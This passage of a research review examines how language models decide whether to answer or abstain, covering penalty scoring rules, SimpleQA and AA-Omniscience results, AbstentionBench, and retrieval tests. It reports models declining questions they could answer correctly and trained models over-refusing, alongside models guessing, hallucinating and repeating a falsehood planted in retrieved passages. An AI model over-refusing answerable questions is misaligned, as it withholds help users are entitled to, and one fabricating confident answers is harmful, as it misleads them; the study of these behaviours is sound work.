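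Many of the 17 models still showed a positive relationship, but it was weak and often appeared on only some of the four question sets. The highest partial correlation was 0.3 for whether the earlier answer was right, and almost 0.5 for how uncertain the model's token probabilities had been. A question's visible difficulty often influenced the models as much or more, and sometimes misled them. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet used delegation well enough to beat both its own accuracy and the teammate's, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

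Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were. Compared with the delegation decisions, these ratings generally tracked visible difficulty more closely and uncertainty in the token probabilities less closely. The delegation game therefore reduces the influence of visible difficulty but does not eliminate it. In another control, selected models had to decide whether to delegate before they could begin an answer, so possible answers could not compete with the option to delegate. The relationship between token-probability uncertainty and delegation became weaker but generally remained.

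These controls measure how hard a question looks, mostly by human standards. Moran and Whiting's results suggest that language models also have similar estimates of how hard a question is, which its length or topic may not capture. Adding other models' accuracy and uncertainty on each question to Ackerman's controls would show how much of the remaining correlation is specific to the model being tested.

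Ackerman's Second Chance Game reduces the role of question difficulty by testing whether a model can predict its own answer. The prompt tells the model that its earlier answer was wrong, without showing that answer, and asks for a different one. The model can't work out which option to avoid just from knowing that the question is hard. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this condition and when told only that their earlier response had been lost. He also checked whether they were guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often on both multiple-choice sets in ways that none of these strategies explained. Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. They were also more likely to change answers they had been unsure about, so uncertainty may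 still account for part of the effect.

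## Scoring rules that penalise wrong answers more than abstentions

In the Delegate Game, a model that has low confidence in its answer can pass the question to a teammate. A chatbot usually has no teammate, but it can abstain. Scoring by accuracy alone gives it no incentive to abstain. An asymmetric penalty does, because a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, then:

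Expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × L

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only when this is above 0. Rearranging gives p × (1 + L) > L, or:

Answer if p > L / (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. The table gives t for four penalties, along with the expected score of a model whose answer to the pen problem is 70% likely to be right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score when p = 0.7 |
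|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

This model should answer at L = 1 and abstain at L = 3. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the optimal policy for a recognition system that can reject some of its inputs.

A tester can also reward abstentions instead of penalising errors. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0. Answering then has an expected score of p, so it beats abstaining when p is above t, the same threshold as under the penalty. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this rule into the penalty rule. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer becomes (0 − 0.75) / 0.25 = −3. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prefer the reward because it is easier to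 understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The conversion is easy to get wrong. As Moon points out, an early version of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) paired the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which actually gives a threshold of 67%.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scale, on which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At t = 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. All three scales rank the same set of responses identically, but their scores are not comparable. None of them helps a model that misjudges p. If a model estimates that its answers are 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%, it will answer too often at L = 3 even if it follows the rule exactly.

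### The SimpleQA example

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, most of the questions had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 hallucinate, so error rates on this test are a poor guide to error rates in ordinary use, but they are still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, and the last two rows below apply the penalty rule to its figures.

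| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score at L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
| Score at L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the two models tie when 22 − 26L = 24 − 75L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good should therefore prefer GPT-5-thinking-mini.

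At L = 1, a model that always abstained would score 0 and beat both GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini. GPT-5-thinking-mini comes close to 0 because it answered 48 of every 100 questions and got 22 of those right, or 46%, just under the 50% needed to break even. It scores above 0 if L is below 0.85, while o4-mini does so only if L is below 0.32.

Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with and without an instruction never to abstain. Without it, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong, while the older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. With it, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy had come from guessing more often.

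The effect of the instruction also shows how well GPT-5-mini had chosen when to abstain. The instruction raised the share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and the share of wrong answers by 55.9. If the model's other answers stayed much the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it would otherwise have declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. A model that abstained at random would have had similar accuracy on both groups of questions.

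### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Guessing always has higher expected accuracy than abstaining. Whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, at least one answer has a small chance of being right, and an abstention is never counted as right. For example, a randomly guessed birthday is right about once in 365 tries.

Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy-based benchmarks push models towards guessing, because developers choose training data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores. They examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice benchmarks GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the software repair benchmark SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. The exception was WildBench, where a grader model marks responses to real user requests out of ten.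 On WildBench, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response containing a hallucination might earn 5 or 6.

The survey shows how ten benchmarks score abstentions, but ten is a small sample of a large field. The survey also does not measure how much the scoring contributed to hallucination in any particular model. Developers can train for reliability even when the headline benchmarks ignore it, as the difference between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini suggests. Three of the paper's four authors have worked for OpenAI.

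### Facts seen once in training

Hallucination also arises before any benchmark is used, during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting errors that holds even if the training text contains no false statements. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that can't be inferred from the question.

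The key quantity is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question the data answers exactly once. If 20% of birthday examples are one-offs, the model should hallucinate on roughly 20% or more of birthday questions. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The share of one-off items in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new, a result that goes back to Alan Turing. With 20% one-offs, about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the training data never gave.
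2. For those people, the training data contains no information about the date, so the model cannot tell the right date from a wrong one.
3. A model that matches its training data gives dates about as often as the data does. It will therefore supply dates for these people too, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

With s as the singleton rate, N as the number of training examples and m as the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

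Error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

The last term, δ, concerns responses to which the model gives more than a certain probability. It is the difference between how often they occur in the model's output and how often they occur in its training data. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that pretraining tends to produce. For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 0.20 and δ is 0, the bound is 18% for 100 million training examples and 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples it is below zero and therefore uninformative.

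The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is drawn at random from equally likely options, independently of the answers to other questions. It also assumes that the model faces questions from the same distribution as in training. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but expect even more errors when it does not hold. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the relationship. The theorem does not explain every hallucination. For instance, models often invent references to publications, although most real publications appear many times in the training data.

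The bound also does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model no longer resembles its training data, which makes δ large. Later training can move a model partway towards this behaviour, provided developers choose among models using scores that do not penalise abstention.

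### The open-rubric experiment

In most tests that penalise errors, the model is not told about the penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are questions that include the scores for correct answers, errors and abstentions. They tested the idea in February 2026 by giving all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5.

They wanted to know which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple protection against hallucination, in which the model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. In the pen problem, a model that answered 15 and then 18 would say "I don't know".

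In the table, the first number in each cell is the score without this check and the second is the score with it.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
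| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The two closed-rubric columns score the same responses, and the difference between them is the error rate. GPT-5 answered 0.49 − 0.05 = 44% of the questions wrongly on its own and 0.42 − 0.28 = 14% with the check. The check removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors but also withheld some right answers, which lowered the model's accuracy by seven points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

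The check raised every score under an open rubric, which Kalai and colleagues treat as evidence for open rubrics. But most of the reversal comes from the penalty, since at L = 1 the check also helped every model under the closed rubric, by at least as much. At L = 0, the open-rubric test used a different procedure: the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. The gains of 0.01 to 0.02 at L = 0 are therefore not evidence that abstaining on inconsistent answers raises accuracy scores.

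Stating the rule did change how the models behaved without the check. At L = 1, their scores rose by between 0.03 (Gemini) and 0.20 (Grok). Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the rubric included an instruction to make its best guess, so its low accuracy under the closed rubric was partly due to caution.

The models did much worse under heavier penalties. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A negative score means that a model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered at L = 3, or less than 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues found that abstentions increased as the threshold rose in all cases but one. The increase was too small, which they describe as strong overconfidence.

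### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve describes the whole range of trade-offs between answering and abstaining, rather than the single trade-off that a score at one penalty describes. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, a tester ranks the answers by confidence and lowers the confidence cutoff step by step, which raises coverage.

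For the previous section's example of a model with six right and four wrong answers, at varied confidence, the curve passes through these points, among others:

| Lowest confidence answered | Coverage | Risk | Total score, L = 1 | Total score, L = 3 | Total score, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 0% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 17% | 4 | 2 | −4 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 14% | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 25% | 4 | 0 | −12 |
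| 0.3 | 100% | 40% | 2 | −6 | −30 |

The best cutoff is 0.6 at L = 1 and 0.8 at the heavier penalties. If the second model in that example, which always reported 0.6, abstained at random, its risk would stay at about 40% no matter how few questions it answered.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a model can have an excellent curve and still choose the wrong point on it. Moon links the curve to the penalty with a simple formula. On the scale that rewards abstention:

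Score above always abstaining = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − t)

Moon applied confidence thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 to the answers of twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The confidence score was the probability that a model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was correct, adjusted using labelled answers. As the threshold rose, average coverage fell from 46% to 17% to 4%, and accuracy on the answered questions rose from 71% to 82% to 89%. The scores therefore contained usable information about which answers were right. When the prompt stated the threshold and the models had to reply with an answer or "I abstain", the threshold made little difference. Coverage was 7%, 9% and 8%, with accuracy between 81% and 84%.

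A test that records only answers and abstentions gives a single point for each model. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, GPT-5-thinking-mini has 48% coverage and 54% risk, and o4-mini has 99% coverage and 76% risk. These points aren't enough to tell which model would make fewer errors if both answered the same number of questions. When instructed never to abstain, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini reached nearly full coverage, with risks of 78% and 80%, so most of the difference between them was in how often they answered.

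### The Distributional Correctness Score

All these rules treat a response as right, wrong or an abstention. They ignore how close the model came to choosing something else. Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, instead scores all the probabilities that a model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question, including an added option of "I don't know":

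DCS = (a × p_correct − b × P_wrong) × (1 − p_idk)

Here p_correct is the probability of the correct option, P_wrong is the total probability of the wrong options, and p_idk is the probability of "I don't know". The weights a and b are normally both 1, so the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose two models both assign the correct option a probability of 40%. The first assigns 59% in total to wrong options and 1% to "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 ≈ −0.19. The second assigns 21% in total to wrong options and 39% to "I don't know", so it scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 ≈ 0.12. Both would get full marks for accuracy because the correct option is the most probable one.

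For a model that must commit fully to an answer or abstain, the threshold for answering is b / (a + b), so a = 1 and b = 3 reproduce the 75% rule. Burns's formal definition requires a to be at least as large as b, which would cap the threshold at 50%, but the paper's examples drop this condition.

DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule, which would give a model its best expected score for reporting its true probabilities. Burns argues that the aim is to reward trustworthy behaviour, not accurate probabilities. If a model that is 60% sure of an answer puts 60% on that answer and 40% on "I don't know", it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an expected score of 0.072. If it puts 100% on the answer, its expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Above the threshold, DCS therefore rewards a model for exaggerating its confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's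 claim that DCS encourages models to express genuine uncertainty.

Burns scored six small models on 12 benchmarks. On half the benchmarks, every model had a negative score. The highest score was 0.19, by Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, where its accuracy was 0.678. Burns interprets the negative scores as a sign of a strong tendency to hallucinate, but the number of answer options also affects the score. A model that spread its probability evenly over four options and "I don't know" would score (0.2 − 0.6) × 0.8 = −0.32. With two options it would score 0, and nearly every score was at or slightly above 0 on COPA, PIQA and Winogrande, which have two options. Comparisons between benchmarks therefore need this even-spread score as a baseline.

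### Who sets the penalty

Facts about language models don't determine how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. OpenAI's guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much, so it is consistent with any positive value of L.

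The choice of scoring rule can determine which method scores highest. Nogueira, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models*, let models abstain on competition mathematics when the probability of any token in the answer was below 0.99. The table gives average total scores on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Always answering | Abstaining when unsure |
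|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.31 | 13.98 |
| 0.25 | 10.39 | 10.28 |
| 0.5 | 6.47 | 6.59 |
| 1 | −1.38 | −0.78 |

Abstaining lowers the score at the two lower penalties and raises it at the two higher ones. The differences are small because the model still answered about 28.7 of the 30 problems, which also means that a probability of 0.99 was a poor guide to whether an answer was right.

Testers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can apply any penalty they like. With an open rubric, readers can apply only the penalty given to the model, because a different one might have changed its responses. The tester then has to run the test again for each penalty.

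### Hidden and stated penalties

Users rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers, so a hidden penalty tests a model's default caution under realistic conditions, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. But it also makes the score depend on whether the model's confidence threshold for answering matches the tester's. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 50%, a reasonable threshold, will look reckless if the tester set L = 9.

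When the penalty is stated, the model doesn't have to guess it, but its score also depends on how well it follows instructions. Moon separates three requirements: abstention must be an available reply, the model must have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and it must compare that estimate with the threshold. Meeting the first requirement alone can increase abstentions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

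In a further test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be correct. Their responsiveness to the threshold averaged 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring it. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely adjusted their abstentions when they had to judge their own answers.

These results come from small open models, but the four frontier models in the Nature experiment did respond to the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models with prompts that set penalties of up to 100 points, which imply a threshold of 99%. According to Moon, the stated penalties only partly changed how often the models abstained. Moon also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. A poor score under an open rubric may therefore reflect bad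 self-knowledge, a failure to apply the rule, or both.

### Rewarding refusal

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on the other 10. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L = 9, the model scores 80 − 90 = −10, which is lower than the 0 scored by a model that refuses every question. This ranking is correct if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong answers to most everyday questions do less harm than that, so a developer who optimised for this score would produce an assistant that abstains too often to be useful.

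Heavy penalties also make it harder to tell good models from bad ones. On the scale that rewards abstention, refusing everything earns 0.9 at t = 0.9, and a perfect model earns 1. In Moon's experiment, at this threshold, both the models that decided for themselves and the external confidence cutoff scored within 0.01 of what refusing everything earns. Reporting coverage next to the score, and testing at L = 0 as well, would show whether a model got a good score by refusing.

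Training can produce the same problem. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to answer or abstain according to stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, then tested it at 0.75. The trained model should have answered the questions that the original model had an estimated probability above 0.75 of answering correctly, but it abstained on about 94% of them. The refusals also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions that the model answered rose from 1% to more than 90%.

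## Benchmarks that test when a model should decline to answer

Which questions a model should decline depends on why an answer would be unwarranted. A scoring rule can reward abstention, but it doesn't identify those questions.

| Why an answer is unwarranted | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | How much heat does a short ton of coal coke give off when burned? (24.8 million Btu) | Abstain |
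| Nobody can know the fact | How many of the 15 leftover pens will the teacher lose next year? | Explain that nobody can know |
| The premise is false | Where does the bacterium *Pennibacter scholaris* live? (The name is invented.) | Say that no such species seems to exist |
| The problem omits a condition | A teacher buys 7 packs of pens and gives 3 pens to each of 23 pupils. How many are left? | Ask how many pens a pack holds |
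| The supplied documents lack the answer | What did the pens cost, according to an order form that lists only quantities? | Say that the form gives no price |

If a question has a known answer, whether a model should abstain depends on what it has learned. One model may have learned the figure for coal coke and another may not, so a tester can't mark abstention as right or wrong in advance. In the other cases, the tester can mark it as right in advance because no model has a sound basis for an answer. The cases can still be hard for a model to tell apart. For example, an invented species looks much like a real one that barely appeared in the training data.

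### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test of whether models decline questions they can't answer is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For instance, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. The developers also tried the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard.

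The models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt includes an instruction to answer only when confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't state a numerical penalty. Another model then marks each response as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted. For the coal coke question, "25" is partly correct because the question specifies one decimal place, and "28.0" is wrong. The two main measures are:

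Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + abstained)

The index uses the penalty rule with L = 1. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on everything would have come fourth. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. They were therefore wrong on about 39% and 49% of all questions, giving them indices of about 0 and −10.

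Models have since improved, and Artificial Analysis has removed the questions that had become too easy. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the current version, whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest index, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When the new version launched in October 2026, 86 models scored almost the same on its public and private questions, so publishing some questions had evidently given them little advantage.

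### Reading the hallucination rate

The hallucination rate leaves out every question that a model answered correctly. To find how often a model is wrong overall, we have to multiply the rate by the share of questions it did not get right:

Wrong answers as a share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57% | 25% |
| Hallucination rate | 86% | 28% |
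| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 37% | 21% |
| Abstained or partly correct | 6% | 54% |
| Index | 20 | 4 |

Model A's hallucination rate is three times Model B's, but it gives less than twice as many wrong answers and has the higher index. Model A is GPT-5.5, which had an accuracy of 57% and an index of 20 on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The other figures in its column follow from those two. Model B is invented for comparison. The two models would tie at a penalty of L = 2, so Model B is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

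A low hallucination rate can be misleading. Jackson and colleagues classed Claude 4.5 Haiku as relatively reliable because its rate was only 26%. But its accuracy was 16%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of the questions, more than it answered correctly. A model can also get a very low rate by abstaining on almost everything. A later copy of the original leaderboard, also titled *AA-Omniscience*, listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. With only about a billion parameters, that model can't have known many of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question.

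The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gets better. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy and index imply that it answers about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, it correctly answered one that it had previously declined. It would give no more wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise to 60%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be divided by 20 questions instead of 21.

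This affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%. In this example, the extra right answers would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, so the model's overall score would fall. The original index doesn't have this problem, because an extra right answer always raises it.

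### Invented species names

AA-Omniscience contains only questions with answers, so a perfect model would never abstain. Questions about invented names test the opposite case, in which any substantive answer is a fabrication. *Score Calculation*, from the German infection research centre Helmholtz HZI, reports a test of 57 models on 200 made-up species names. The best models claimed moderate or extensive knowledge of at most 0.5% of the names, while the weakest did so for about 65%. If claims of limited knowledge also count as hallucinations, the rates range from 0.5% to 92%.

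A model earns three points for declining, two for claiming limited knowledge, one for intermediate knowledge and none for extensive knowledge, and its score is the average over all the names. Weak claims therefore still earn substantial credit. A model that falsely claimed limited knowledge of all 200 species would score 2.0, the same as one that declined two thirds of the names and falsely claimed extensive knowledge of the rest.

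A model that declined every question about species would get a perfect score of 3. The score therefore needs a companion test with real species, including obscure ones, to show whether the model can tell real names from invented ones.

### AbstentionBench and missing premises

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. The unanswerable ones include those with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports the benchmark's best-known finding, that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in subjects the training had covered. The average comes from only two pairs of models, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version.

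Mathematics problems with missing premises suggest how this could happen. If the pen problem doesn't give the pack size, a model should ask for it. But a model trained only on solvable problems, with a reward for the right number, has never gained anything by asking, so it may assume that a pack holds 10 pens and answer 1. Ravikumar describes reasoning models that similarly used additional reasoning to make up missing context on AbstentionBench. Ravikumar also summarises a related experiment by Yin and colleagues, which found that training on GSM8K's arithmetic problems made models more likely to call software tools they didn't have, although the training involved no tools.

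Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, measured each stage of training separately. They first trained models on worked mathematics solutions, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. They also tested their own method, which adds an earlier stage that trains the model to judge which of two solutions has better reasoning. The table gives F1 scores on AbstentionBench for models given no instruction about abstaining. F1 combines precision, the share of abstentions that were warranted, with recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

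| Model | Before training | After worked solutions | After reinforcement learning | With the added comparison stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 48.3 | 63.3 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.1 | 61.2 | 58.6 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.3 | 60.3 | 45.4 | 56.5 |

Reinforcement learning lowered every score, which supports the original finding. But the three Qwen models each lost under three points and still finished well above where they had started. Only the Llama model ended up worse at abstaining than before any of this training. The harm therefore came from the stage that rewarded final answers, not from learning mathematics in general, and its size varied greatly between models.

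The comparison stage helped, but the 14-billion-parameter model trained with it still abstained on only 52% of the questions it should have declined. Li and colleagues also found labelling errors in AbstentionBench, and they ran each question only once, so differences of a point or two between models may not mean much.

One remedy is to train models on unanswerable problems. Li and colleagues tried this with about 23,000 unanswerable mathematics problems, mixed with 57,000 answerable ones. The example solution for each unanswerable problem ended with a statement that the answer was unknown or that the problem was self-contradictory. These models had higher F1 scores on AbstentionBench than models trained with the comparison stage, but they also refused many questions that had answers. With a prompt that invited abstention, the 14-billion-parameter version answered 68.1% of the answerable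 questions correctly, compared with 84.0% for the comparison-trained model.

### Unnecessary abstention

Unnecessary abstention means declining a question that the model could have answered correctly:

Unnecessary abstention rate = questions the model can answer but declines / all questions the model can answer

It is hard to tell whether a model that declined a question could have answered it. One way to find out is to ask again and require an answer. When Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini's share of right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. The model had therefore declined about 27% of the questions it could get right (roughly 5.8 of the 21.8 points), which is its unnecessary abstention rate. This is an upper estimate of lost knowledge, since some of the forced answers must have been lucky guesses.

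The rate is this high, even though only about 9% of the forced answers were right, because GPT-5-mini had declined many questions. A developer needs the 9% figure to see that most abstentions prevented an error, and the 27% figure to see how much abstaining reduced the number of correct answers.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, instead identifies answerable questions by giving a model good evidence. The model first answers questions using passages that contain the answers, under an instruction to abstain if the passages are insufficient. The questions it gets right form its "capability set". Setiawan then changes the passages or the instructions and tests the model on this set again. The False Abstention Cost is the share of the set on which the model now abstains. If a model got 300 questions right and then abstained on 45 of them, its False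 Abstention Cost would be 45 / 300 = 15%.

This measure does not penalize a model for declining questions it cannot answer, but it misses habitual caution. A model that needlessly declined 400 of 500 questions in the first round would have a smaller capability set, and its False Abstention Cost under those conditions would be zero by definition.

### Answers missing from the documents

Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software searches a collection of documents and gives the most relevant passages to a language model. The model should answer from the passages or respond that they don't contain the answer. Setiawan's benchmark, GRAB-RAG, tests three small models (3.8 to 8 billion parameters) on the same questions with different passages. In one condition, the passages are on a related topic but lack the answer. In another, Setiawan planted a falsehood in one passage.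 For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", for example, Setiawan replaced Tami Lynn with Anne Archer.

The models were told to abstain when the passages were insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions whose answers were missing from the passages. When the passages contained a planted falsehood, they answered 41.6% of questions on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason about the evidence first made little difference. Having them abstain when the answer from the passages conflicted with their answer from memory reduced the 41.6% to 13.3%, but also discarded many correct answers.

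Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. This standard is demanding because the instructions limited the models to the supplied passages, and one of those passages seemed to answer the question. A model could reject Anne Archer as the answer only by using knowledge from its training. The experiment shows that these models can detect missing evidence, but that detecting false evidence is a different and harder task.

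*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products in August 2026. Every product received the same collection of documents, one for each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. A check found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. The study kept these documents and used the 18 questions to test whether the products would decline. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing and a wrong answer lost four, so answering was worthwhile only above 80% confidence. The products were not told about this rule.

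Any answer to one of the 18 questions also lost four points, even if it was correct, because the product must have taken it from the model's memory. In the last column, correct answers to those questions count like any others.

| System | Right | Abstained | Answered when the document lacked the answer | Average score | Average score without the special rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 | 0.862 | 0.872 |
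| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | Exempt | −1.933 | −1.933 |

Each of the 18 questions ran three times, giving 54 trials. Gemini clearly differed from the other two products, but the gap between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is a single question. Gemini had the highest accuracy but lost first place to OpenAI under the penalty. About two thirds of OpenAI's lead comes from the special rule, since 33 of Gemini's 53 answers were correct. Whether those correct answers deserve a penalty depends on the purpose of the product. A correct answer helps a user who wants a public fact, but a law firm asking about its own contracts needs to know that the answer came from those contracts. Although do Rosario and colleagues expect that a product that never declines will invent answers about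 private documents, they did not test this.

In the same data, CustomGPT.ai declined to answer 289 questions whose answers were in the collection, about 10% of all such questions. For 258 of them, its search had returned no citations, so the language model was probably right to abstain and the error was in the search.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclosed this and published their data, and their product came last of the three. They also found that the prompts for OpenAI's and Gemini's products included an instruction to decline when the documents lacked an answer, while the prompt for CustomGPT.ai's did not. This makes CustomGPT.ai's restraint more notable and Gemini's 53 answers a more serious failure. But the Gemini product ran a smaller Flash model with minimal reasoning, so its result may not apply to Google's stronger models.

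### Instructions that force an answer

Instructions can also discourage abstention. *The Compliance Trap* (Kumar, 2026) tested how 11 models behaved under pressure on 291 tasks. In 133 tasks, the models answered multiple-choice questions, some of them unanswerable. In 33, they had to ask for clarification of an ambiguous request, and in 125, they had to find errors in draft solutions.

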